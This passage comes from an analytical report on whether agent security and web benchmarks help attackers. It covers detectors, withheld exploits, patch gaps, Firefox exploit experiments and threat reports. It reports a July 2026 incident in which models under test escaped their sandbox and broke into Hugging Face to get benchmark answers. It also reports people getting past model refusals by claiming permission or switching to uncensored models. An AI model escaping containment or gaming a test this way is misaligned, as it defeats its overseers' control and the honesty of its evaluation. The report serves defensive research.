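OpenClawBench's labels are public, so withholding its detector would be much less useful. Liu and colleagues released 26,503 labelled trajectories, the training code and a guide that defines each fault. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the labels. The main detector, a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, reads a trajectory and outputs one of six symbols, which stand for "normal" and five kinds of fault.

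On the test set, the detector had an F1 score of 0.729, compared with 0.426 for GPT-5.4 and 0.372 for Gemma 3 before fine-tuning. This probably flatters the detector, because the researchers also used the test set to choose the training schedule, and the labels came from the same language model as the training labels. They therefore also compared detectors with human labels on 300 trajectories, with and without the guide in the prompt:

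| Detector | F1 without the guide | F1 with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.557 | 0.600 |
| Gemma 3 12B, not fine-tuned | 0.284 | 0.293 |
| Gemma 4 31B, not fine-tuned | 0.448 | 0.750 |
| MiniMax-M3, not fine-tuned | 0.303 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.4, not fine-tuned | 0.286 | 0.557 |

Training the detector took about five hours on eight A100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, an attacker could repeat it for $80. But the attacker might not need to train anything, because the open-weight model Gemma 4 did better with the guide than the fine-tuned detector. The ranking is uncertain because only 25 of the 300 trajectories contained faults, but the fine-tuned detector has no clear advantage that withholding its weights would protect. The guide may be more useful to an attacker than the weights, and honest researchers need it to understand the labels.

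Reducing the six labels to "normal" and "faulty" would give honest users less information, but the loss would be smaller than the number of labels suggests. On the main test set, the detector correctly identified the most common fault in 179 of 202 cases. It detected a fault in 16 of the 22 cases of the two rarest faults, but misidentified it every time.

Liu and colleagues see no need for controlled access, partly because the detector "only classifies trajectories as anomalous or normal". Anyone could still use those classifications as a reward, but releasing the detector openly seems reasonable because it adds so little to what people can do with the public data and ordinary models.

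### Capacity limits as a stated safeguard

AgentForesight is the clearest example of a paper that presents limited capacity as a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues answered "yes" to the safeguards question on the NeurIPS checklist and described their model as a "compact binary continue-or-alarm classifier". This understates the model's output, because each alarm comes with written reasoning and identifies the faulty step, the agent responsible and what went wrong. The researchers also released the training data, and each training run took about six hours on two H200 chips.

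Other authors rely on a model's narrow purpose. *Harness-1* (2026), a paper about search agents, lists as a safeguard that the planned release is a component for finding information, not a general web agent. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) considered safeguards unnecessary partly because their two small models are "not generative models that produce dual-use content". But these are language models that choose and call software tools, and the researchers trained them to cope better with unreliable conditions. After a tool failed, one of them recovered in 41.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for a similar model without this training. A spammer could also use that persistence, although a model with three billion parameters probably adds little to what is already available.

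None of these papers tests whether its limit reduces misuse, and there appears to be no published test for any benchmark. A good test would give some simulated attackers the full classifier, others a limited version, and others only the public data. If those with only the data did as well as those with the full classifier, limiting it would have achieved nothing. The fingerprinting and OpenClawBench results suggest this is likely whenever the labelled data are public.

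## Holding back solutions and controlling access

To limit misuse, a team can withhold part of a benchmark or share it only with people it has some reason to trust. Either choice makes the benchmark less useful to honest researchers. How much it hinders an attacker depends mainly on how hard the missing part is to rebuild.

### What a team can withhold

| Part | What withholding it prevents | What an attacker can do instead |
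|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the written instructions that steer an agent | Copying instructions that someone has already tested | Write new ones, or have a model write them |
| Working exploits | Using an exploit directly or training a model on it | Build one from the public description or patch |
| Private test tasks | Training on the tasks that decide the final score | Train on the public tasks |
| Newly found flaws | Attacks on a flaw that nobody has fixed | Find the flaw independently |

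A private test set protects the accuracy of a benchmark's scores more than it prevents misuse. If a team builds 100 security tasks, it might publish 70 and keep 30 for the final scores. A model that has memorised answers to the public tasks will do much worse on the private ones, which exposes the memorisation. But an attacker can still train a model on the 70 public tasks. Withholding more tasks would slow the attacker further, but would also leave other researchers less to study or check.

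Controlled access is a middle option between publishing a file and withholding it. In the simplest form, people ask the team for the file. A stricter team also makes applicants prove who they are and accept conditions, so that it at least knows who received the file if something goes wrong. A team can also keep the files, run other people's agents on them and return only the scores. This exposes the least, but the team has to pay for the computers and keep the service running for years.

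AI companies control access to models in a similar way, through programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Wang and colleagues used for ExploitGym. They also affect how dangerous a published benchmark is, because a hard security task is of little use to an attacker without a capable model. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that open-weight models had not yet matched the restricted ones. By October, the best open-weight model matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If that gap holds, restricting a model delays attackers by about half a year.

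Some restrictions are meant to be temporary. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese company Z.ai was limiting access to its new model GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments. By the end of October the model was widely available, and researchers had used it to attack a web browser.

### The Illinois prompts

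An early example of withholding is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, by Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois. The researchers tested whether agents could exploit 15 known flaws in real software. They gave GPT-4 a browser, a command line, a few other tools and the public description of each flaw, and it exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts.

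The researchers published the list of flaws, the agent's general design and its average cost of $3.52 per attempt. They withheld the prompt "for ethical reasons" and because OpenAI had explicitly asked that it not be released. Other researchers could request a copy.

This probably did not hold attackers back for long. The prompt was 1,056 tokens (roughly 800 words), and the whole agent took 91 lines of code. The paper also describes the prompt in general terms, as detailed instructions that encouraged the agent to be creative and keep trying. A competent programmer could probably have written a workable substitute within a few days.

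The results also depended heavily on the model and the public descriptions of the flaws, neither of which the researchers could withhold. The agent exploited none of the flaws when any of nine other models replaced GPT-4. GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7% without the descriptions. These comparisons didn't vary the prompt, so they don't show how much it contributed.

Withholding the prompt also meant that nobody could repeat the experiment exactly without asking the researchers for it. This was a minor scientific drawback as long as the researchers answered requests. But an attacker could also ask, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers would distinguish an attacker's request from a legitimate one.

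### What the same group released with CVE-Bench

A year later, several of the same researchers were much more open. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) released the code and data for *CVE-Bench* and put the agents' prompts in an appendix. In their impact statement, they point out that the flaws, exploits and software were already public, and encourage people to use the benchmark responsibly.

The researchers built a working exploit for each flaw to prove that the task was possible, but they did not release the exploits. Setting up an application and reproducing its exploit typically took 5 to 24 hours per flaw, or 200 to 960 hours for all 40. Anyone who downloads the environments still saves part of that time.

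The project's code page, uiuc-kang-lab's *CVE-Bench*, includes one exploit as an example and offers the rest on request. It says they are withheld "to prevent data contamination", which happens when solutions get into a model's training data and inflate its later scores. It doesn't mention misuse. It also says the public verifiers are sufficient for testing agents.

A team's reason for withholding exploits affects who should get a copy. If the team is worried about contamination, it can share them with anyone who promises not to post them, and publish them when the benchmark is no longer in use. If it is worried about misuse, it needs to know who is asking and why, and it has less reason to publish later if some systems still have the flaws.

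A measure can also prevent contamination without affecting misuse. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they no longer store the benchmark's secret values in its code. The environment now generates them when it starts, so a model can't recall them from training. An attacker can practise breaking into the applications exactly as before.

Withholding the exploits has become less effective as models have improved. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists published results on CVE-Bench, rising from at most 12.5% in March 2025 to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The 90% result apparently covers only 34 of the 40 tasks, and both results come from the first version of the benchmark, whose verifiers sometimes accepted failed attacks. Correcting one such fault in nine tasks lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

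Even allowing generously for such errors, a model that solves most of the tasks can rebuild most of the withheld exploits. The public environments and verifiers make this easier, because an attacker can keep running the model until the verifier accepts an answer. Access to the exploits would probably have saved an attacker a lot of work in early 2025, but much less a year later.

### ExploitGym's rules

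ExploitGym used separate rules for choosing which flaws to include, publishing information about them, and handling anything new that the tests revealed.

The benchmark includes only flaws that the original software's developers had already fixed in the project's own code ("upstream"), so that it doesn't draw attention to flaws that have no fix.

The rule on content mostly concerns the kernelCTF entries. The team removed their exploitation details by having people and an AI agent cut each full exploit down to an input that triggers the flaw. The other kernel flaws come from syzbot, Google's automatic testing service for the kernel, whose reports already contain only a short triggering program.

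Without this editing, the agent would receive a finished exploit and the test would be pointless. The editing does less for security, because the full entries are still public. To allow for this in scoring, Wang and colleagues told the judge to look for agents that had merely reproduced a known public exploit. The editing would protect the public more if the team had obtained the exploits privately.

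The team promised to withhold files related to newly discovered flaws until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. If the team reported a flaw on 1 March, it could publish the files on 1 April if the developers released a patch that day, or on 30 May if there were still no patch. The deadline puts pressure on slow developers, but it also means that the files may be published before a patch exists.

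The promise also covers newly discovered exploitation techniques, but a patch may not do much against these, because one technique can work on many flaws and fixing one flaw leaves the others exploitable. Ninety days may be enough to repair a program but not to redesign a defence that thousands of programs rely on.

Agents often broke in through flaws other than the ones they had been given, so before publishing a trajectory, the team has to find out whether the agent used an old flaw or a new one. Otherwise, the trajectory could disclose an unpatched flaw.

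### Why a public fix is not yet protection

A fix has to pass through several stages before it protects anyone:

1. The developers change the source code. In an open-source project, anyone can usually see the change at once.
2. They include the change in a release, often together with many others.
3. The user's device downloads the release.
4. The user restarts the program or the device, which is often necessary before the new version runs.

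An attacker can start work at the first stage. Security researchers call the time between the first and last stages the patch gap. The gap can be longer for a component that other companies build into their products, because each company has to adopt the fix and send it to its customers.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study for Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) examined 18 fixes to the JavaScript engine in the Firefox browser. The median fix was released 19 days after it became public, which is fast for the industry. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues used the timetable of Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations as a guide. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Medical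 devices and industrial control systems can wait much longer for patches because their owners can't easily shut them down.

The delay used to be less dangerous because specialists needed days or weeks to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. WannaCry, a destructive worm that spread around the world in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, cited by Xiao and colleagues, found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws.

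Claude Mythos Preview built exploits from eight of the 18 Firefox fixes, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla had published the fix for that first flaw 18 days before the release that included it. The test was easier than a real attack, though, because it used only the JavaScript engine, without the rest of the browser's protections.

The same study suggests that choosing flaws with low official ratings for exploitability wouldn't make a benchmark safe. Microsoft had rated 14 of the study's 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control of the system through one rated unlikely.

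### Testing the patched-only rule on Firefox

Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, so an ordinary attacker couldn't have repeated these tests with it. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tried a similar task with GLM 5.3, which anyone could use by then. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) summarise the results in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.

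For each Firefox version, the model received the browser, some simple tools and the information public on the day of release. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, a German news article on the report, explains that Mozilla publishes security fixes in its source code, described as ordinary improvements, before shipping them. The researchers told GLM 5.3 to look for fixes that had not yet reached the standard release. Without further help, it had to work out which changes concerned security and choose which flaws to exploit.

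The goal was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM 5.3 achieved this against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

| Test | What the model started with | Working exploits | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
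| Mythos Preview, Firefox's JavaScript engine | Each fix, its severity rating and the engine before and after | For 8 of 18 fixes | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, Windows kernel | The compiled code before and after each patch, and Microsoft's notice | For 8 of 21 patches | About $2,000 each |
| GLM 5.3, complete Firefox browser | Each version and the public information at its release | For 6 of 6 versions | About $1,000 each |

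The $1,000 figure leaves out the cost of getting started. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is at least $16,700 for each of the six versions. An attacker who could skip the failed experiments would pay less, and one who already had a working set-up might pay close to $1,000 for each new version.

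The public fixes alone were not always enough for an attack. Every attack on the most recent versions also relied on a separate flaw that was not public. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Future attacks should be harder, at least until someone finds a replacement. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000 more, although they warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

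Despite these caveats, the experiment shows a weakness in the patched-only rule. Each flaw was "patched upstream" once Mozilla put the fix in its public code, so a benchmark team could have added it that day without breaking the rule, even though Firefox users would still have been running the vulnerable version. Before those users updated, a ready-made environment and a triggering input could have saved an attacker some of the 12 to 48 hours.

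The weakness is most serious for benchmarks that keep adding recent flaws. ExploitGym is a fixed collection, and many of its flaws were probably old when its paper appeared in May 2026. One V8 flaw that the paper describes in detail was reported in October 2025, seven months earlier. Most people with automatic updates will have the patch for a flaw that old, and the benchmark adds little to what an attacker can get from the public fix.

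A better rule would count from the release that contains the fix, or at least allow time for that release to come out. Xiao and colleagues tested only Firefox flaws whose fixes had been in the public code for at least 90 days. With the median gap of 19 days between public fix and release, users have about 71 days to install the update. That would protect nearly everyone whose browser updates itself, though no waiting period protects a device that never receives updates. The wait would inconvenience a benchmark team very little, since a flaw is just as good a test three months later unless models have learned about it in training.

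Most remedies Ament and colleagues suggest are for software developers. They recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, getting them to users faster, and not patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. If developers follow this advice, "patched upstream" will be a better sign that users are protected.

The experiment also suggests that access controls can fail when they rely on a stated purpose. Ament and colleagues described their task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them. They write that their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's. A benchmark team that releases exploits to anyone who claims to be doing research should expect the same problem.

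### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to get solutions to two security benchmarks. OpenAI (2026) was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure their full ability. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and targeted Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that it might hold the answers.

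Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. According to Hugging Face's later technical report, which Axios' *Scoop* quotes, the only customer assets the models accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges, stored in five datasets. The models also reached some of Hugging Face's internal credentials.

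The models were looking for test answers. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, and nothing in its account suggests that they were seeking exploits to attack anyone else. The incident therefore did not involve a criminal reusing a benchmark, and it is not evidence that criminals want these solutions. Someone able to break into Hugging Face could probably find something more valuable there than exploits for old flaws.

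The incident shows that withholding a file takes more than deciding not to publish it. The solutions were only as secure as the service that stored them, and the models reached them without applying for access. Restricting access to the models did not help either, because the unreleased model was available only inside OpenAI, which was running the test. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its access programme, after providers' safety filters had blocked some of Hugging Face's own investigation.

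Controlled access can make solutions harder to protect because every approved recipient may keep a copy. If each copy had an independent 2% chance of leaking in a year (an invented figure), 20 copies would have a 33% chance of at least one leak. The real risk could be lower if all the recipients were very careful, or higher because one break-in at a shared hosting service might expose many copies at once. This is a good argument for a team to run other people's agents on its own machines when the solutions are especially sensitive.

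A leak also contaminates the benchmark, and the team may have to replace the affected tasks. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, but future models could also try to get the answers whenever they can work out where to find them.

Teams can reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies of their solutions, encrypting them and storing the key elsewhere. They can also keep the solutions off any network that a tested agent might reach. ExploitGym's flag check doesn't need a stored exploit, so a team could keep its reference solutions offline except when checking that a task still works after a change.

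## What is known about actual misuse

No publicly documented attack, spam campaign or scraping operation appears to have used files from an agent benchmark. There also appears to be no study comparing misuse with and without a release safeguard, such as a licence or a withheld solution. In the July 2026 break-in, AI models took benchmark solutions to pass a test, and nobody has reported an attack that used those solutions. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from companies' reports on attackers and studies of published exploit code.

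### The closest cases

The closest to a direct case is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports on how attackers use AI. According to the May edition, attackers experimented with wooyun-legacy, a public project that gives Anthropic's coding harness a digest of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases. WooYun, a Chinese bug-bounty platform, collected the cases between 2010 and 2016. The digest is meant to help a model look for flaws as an expert would, much as contest write-ups helped models in the CTF-Dojo experiments.

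The project is reference material, not a benchmark, but its use shows that some attackers look for public security data to improve their agents. Google's investigators don't say whether it made these attackers more successful.

The same report describes attackers running agents in "intentionally vulnerable testing environments", apparently to make their attack code more reliable before using it on real targets. A security benchmark would serve this purpose well. But the report doesn't name the environments, and attackers have many alternatives to benchmarks, because security courses have long used deliberately vulnerable practice applications.

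### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Attackers try to hide what they do, so the cases that become public are not a representative sample. Goldstein and Sastry make this point about observed AI misuse in general. With benchmarks, investigators may also be unable to tell that one helped the attacker, even when they have the attacker's files.

In May, for example, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. The investigators inferred from the script's textbook style and an invented severity score that a model had helped to write it. They didn't think the model was Gemini, but they didn't name another. Nobody can work out which environments a developer trained the model on unless they can identify the model from the exploit.

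Companies also publish only some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. An earlier Anthropic analysis covered 832 banned accounts, which were only those the company had enough detail about, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations from that analysis using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and found that it had no codes yet for agents that run whole attacks. An investigator who follows such a catalogue is unlikely to record where an agent's harness came from.

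The strength of the evidence depends on how likely an investigator is to recognise each case:

**chance of no report = (1 − chance of reporting one case)ⁿ**, where n is the number of cases

The lack of reports is probably some evidence against widespread copying of recognisable benchmark files, but almost no evidence about misuse through models trained on benchmarks. If investigators had a 5% chance of recognising and reporting each attacker who copied files, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 60% with ten attackers and less than 1% with a hundred. If the attackers instead used a model trained on the benchmark, and the chance of tracing this were 0.1% per case, all hundred cases would go unreported about 90% of the time. These percentages are invented and the calculation assumes that cases are independent, but the pattern is probably right.

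### Which tools attackers used

The following cases come from threat reports by Anthropic and Google, and from Talos, Cisco's security research group, which collected AI logs and other files that attackers left on computers.

| Case | Tools that investigators named | Most similar part of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected China-linked attacker, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform | Hexstrike and Strix, agent frameworks for security testing | Harness |
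| APT31, a China-based group, against US targets | Hexstrike with Gemini | Harness |
| Russian espionage group, mainly against Ukraine and European governments | Its own malware, with automated Claude workflows | Harness |
| Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | TruffleHog, a program that searches files for passwords and keys | None |
| French-speaking operator, against web servers worldwide | Public exploit code for a flaw called React2Shell | Reference solution |
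| Bulk-mail operator | PowerMTA, a mail server, with software that a model wrote | None |
| Spanish-speaking attacker, against Telegram apps | OpenClaw, an agent framework, and an uncensored model | Harness |

None of the named tools comes from an agent benchmark. But the investigators didn't list every file, so a benchmark could have played a part they didn't notice or mention.

#### Exploitation

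Hexstrike connects a language model to ordinary security tools and lets the model choose which to run. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February edition describes how APT31, posing as a security researcher, tried Hexstrike and asked Gemini to analyse test results for specific American targets. In the Japanese case, described in the May edition, the attacker combined Hexstrike with a memory system so that the agent could keep track of what it had learned about the target. Strix then looked for vulnerabilities and checked them.

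These frameworks can do the same job for an attacker as a benchmark's harness, and their developers built them to test real systems. Anthropic names another, PentAGI, and notes that such public frameworks give anyone who downloads them much of the machinery that a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025. An attacker therefore has little reason to adapt a benchmark's harness, which supports the earlier estimate that a copied harness adds little.

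Attackers also build their own agent platforms. According to CyberInsider, Google's investigators found one on an exposed server that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. The investigators had not yet seen an attacker run an operation entirely without people. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a broader move from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work together.

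The best example of published exploit code turning into attacks involves React2Shell, a flaw in software that many websites use. Talos found that an operator had used a model to gather public research on the flaw and expand public exploit code into a system for stealing passwords and keys. Its target list had 9,180 servers, and the files Talos recovered contained output from 54. Talos judged that the operator was better at running attacks than at writing software, and saw no sign of original vulnerability research. A working exploit from a benchmark could help someone like this if enough servers still had the flaw.

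#### Spam and scraping

A bulk-mail operator had a model build a system to find out which old email addresses still worked. The system sent each address a real message about a "privacy policy update" and recorded whether it arrived. It was designed for tens of millions of addresses. The model did most of the programming and also ran the servers, while the operator often typed little more than "u do it".

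The skills that ClawBench measures would have been of little use here, because this was not a browser agent filling in forms. The operator mostly had trouble with delivery. The messages' digital signatures had a fault throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit how much mail it would accept. The logs support the earlier point that volume and websites' defences matter more to a spammer than knowing how to do the task.

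Anthropic reports that a ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. This scraping was a job for an ordinary program rather than a browser agent.

These cases suggest that a web benchmark's tasks would have contributed very little to these two operations, but a few striking examples can't show what most spammers and scrapers do.

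### What happens after someone publishes exploit code

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish working exploits, and there is more data on that question than on benchmarks.

In a 2020 study, the Cyentia Institute, a research company, used data from the security company Kenna and other sources to examine 473 vulnerabilities that had become public in 2019 and that attackers had exploited. These were under 3% of the more than 17,000 vulnerabilities that Duo Security says became public that year. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers followed the exploited vulnerabilities over 15 months and recorded when the patch, the exploit code and the first detected attack appeared.

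Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that exploit code came out before the patch for about a third of the vulnerabilities studied. In those cases, attackers had an average head start of 47 days.

The study provides evidence only about the timing of attacks. It can't show that publication makes an attack more likely, because attackers had exploited every vulnerability in the sample. Another weakness is that, according to Duo Security, the study's definition of exploit code included code that attackers had developed themselves, as well as demonstrations by researchers and tests for defenders. An attacker's own code would naturally exist before the attack.

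Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* mentions the researchers' caveat that published code may help security companies write signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise attacks. If so, publication would speed up the discovery of attacks that were already happening.

A larger 2021 study, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, reports that exploitation began an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. Early publication did not lead to faster signatures or earlier repairs, which makes the detection explanation less convincing and weakens the argument that early publication helps defenders.

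Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that vulnerabilities with public exploit code had nearly 15 times the exploitation activity of those without, but that about two-thirds of the exploitations seen in companies' systems had no known public code. The two figures must measure exploitation differently, because a fifteenfold difference in total activity would leave only about 6% for vulnerabilities without public code. Public exploit code existed for only 6.5% of all vulnerabilities, and most of those showed no sign of exploitation.

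#### Severe flaws attract both exploit code and attackers

Researchers are more likely to write exploits for flaws that give full control of popular programs, and attackers are also more interested in those flaws. The fifteenfold difference therefore doesn't measure the effect of publication.

An invented example shows how large a false effect this can produce. Suppose there are 1,000 severe flaws and 10,000 minor ones. Researchers publish exploits for 400 of the severe flaws and 200 of the minor ones. Attackers ignore the published exploits, and attack 20% of severe flaws and 1% of minor ones.

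| | Flaws | Severe flaws attacked | Minor flaws attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With published exploits | 600 | 80 | 2 | 13.7% |
| Without | 10,400 | 120 | 98 | 2.1% |

Flaws with published exploits seem more than six times as likely to be attacked, although publication had no effect.

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined exploits for sale on a criminal market. Attackers used 93% of the critical vulnerabilities traded there, compared with 62% of the others. A study of how publication affects exploitation would therefore have to compare flaws of similar severity, preferably in similar software.

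Another approach is to compare attacks on the same flaw before and after disclosure, which keeps the flaw's severity constant. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises an older study of this kind by Bilge and Dumitraş, which used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. This is strong evidence that public information can increase attacks. But disclosure includes much more than exploit code, and attackers already knew these 18 flaws were worth using.

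The recorded dates of first exploitation are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to establish when exploitation began for 3,758 vulnerabilities. For 2,401 of them, the earliest available date was the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability as exploited, which can be years after the first attack. In an early version of their data, one source had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. Anyone who used those dates to study the effects of publication would have wrongly found that attacks often began the day the code came out. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected the error, but nothing suggests that earlier researchers checked for it.

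Taken together, the studies make it likely that publishing a working exploit before the patch helps attackers, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

### How far the exploit studies apply to benchmarks

The clearest results are for exploit code published before a patch. The 47-day and 98-day figures probably overstate how much the files in ExploitGym and ExploitBench would help an attacker, because both benchmarks contain only patched flaws and mostly don't supply working exploits.

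A benchmark's reference solution could, however, be more dependable than an exploit from a random website. Benchmark developers have usually confirmed that each task works, and they supply the vulnerable program with it. Ordinary exploit code may be incomplete or hard to run. To study this problem, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 reports of such code, and they describe the difficulty of reproducing it as one reason for the lack of earlier research.

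An old patch also protects some users much better than others. The 2021 Cyentia study found that organisations took about 22 days to reach a certain level of repair for flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but more than 900 days for Linux or SAP (business software). If organisations are still as slow, many machines may lack patches for some of ExploitGym's Linux kernel flaws, although the figure covers Linux flaws in general, not just the kernel.

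None of the exploit studies measured anything like a model learning a skill from a benchmark's environment, so the comparison does not hold at all for training. The studies don't cover web benchmarks either, because copying a form-filling task isn't much like copying an exploit.

### Filters on the model

Researchers can measure the effect of a control on the model much more directly, because they can switch it on and off while keeping everything else the same. In the filter test by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, OpenAI's defaults stopped GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88.2% of ExploitGym attempts. In the remaining attempts, the agent made an average of 4.4 valid requests to the model but got no further than studying the target.

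The ExploitGym result is much stronger evidence than exists for any safeguard on benchmark files, but it is narrow, partly because ExploitGym used only default prompts. In the logs that Talos collected, most attackers got models to cooperate without sophisticated techniques, often just by claiming to have permission. One attacker was building a tool to overload other people's servers, and the model raised serious objections only after it had written a working version. The logs don't contradict the ExploitGym result, because they involve different models and mostly easier tasks, but they are a good reason not to expect 100% blocking outside the test.

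The test also covers only one provider. Anthropic's September report gives some evidence about its own safeguards. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse it describes involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra protections against cyberattacks. Those protections may well have helped, but the models were available for only part of the period, and Mythos only to selected organisations, so attackers had fewer chances to misuse them. The report also can't include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

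Attackers can also get around a provider's safeguards by changing models. When a model refused to help the Spanish-speaking attacker find flaws in a Telegram app, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In at least one case, the agent then copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

Filters can also stop defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's investigators wanted to analyse the attack logs with AI models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the company's explanation that the commercial providers' filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The investigators finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Attackers can also use open-weight models to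 avoid filters.

#### Restricted access to Mythos Preview

Restricting a model to selected organisations is a stronger control. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it to a group of large American firms for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which had no access.

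The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix them. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. The number exploited didn't change.

The share of disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall simply because disclosures rise. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 vulnerabilities, the share is 1.4%, but if they exploit 14 of 2,500, it is under 0.6%. The unchanged number of exploited vulnerabilities is therefore more useful than the falling share. It suggests that firms can publish many more flaws without causing more attacks, at least when they fix them promptly. This is mildly reassuring for benchmarks made of patched flaws.

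The study doesn't show that the restriction itself prevented attacks, because that would require a comparison with a world in which everyone had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also chose which firms got access, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk checked the results against large firms outside China, but ended that comparison in May because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June.

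### A study that could measure a safeguard's effect

A similar comparison could work for benchmarks if researchers chose at random what to release and when. A team might randomly divide its tasks into three groups, then publish one openly, offer the second under controlled access, and hold back the third for a year. Each group would have about the same mix of severe and minor flaws, so severity would not skew the comparison. Staggering the releases would help separate the effect of publication from that of other events, such as the launch of a better model.

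The basic calculation compares changes over time:

**effect of release = change in attacks on released flaws − change in attacks on withheld flaws**

In an invented example, attacks on the released flaws rise from 10 to 16 a month, and attacks on the withheld flaws rise from 10 to 12. The estimated effect of release is the difference between these increases: 6 − 2, or 4 extra attacks a month.

The formula can mislead if attackers change targets. If attacks on released flaws rise from 10 to 13 while attacks on withheld flaws fall from 10 to 7, it gives an effect of 6, although the total is still 20. Mosk found a similar shift among independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Those who had worked only on the code of firms with Mythos Preview reported 57% fewer flaws there afterwards and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. A benchmark study would therefore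 need to report total attacks as well as the difference between groups.

#### Access logs and marker strings

The researchers would need some way to trace the benchmark's files to tell whether attackers had used it, because counting attacks on each flaw would not show this.

Access logs would record when people downloaded each group of tasks and, under controlled access, who they were. If an attack tool appeared before anyone had downloaded the relevant tasks, those tasks can't have been its source. The logs would not record anyone who got a copy from another site.

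Marker strings, such as an unusual variable name in a script, would help investigators trace copied benchmark material. AgentHarm's canary string is the same in every copy, but a study of misuse would need a different marker for each group of tasks and, under controlled access, for each recipient. Investigators who found a marker in an attacker's files would then know which release it came from.

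A web benchmark could include a marker, such as an invented shop with a real email address that the researchers control. A message to that address would show that someone had run the task outside the test environment. Most messages would probably come from honest researchers who had made a mistake, so the team would have to check each one against the logs.

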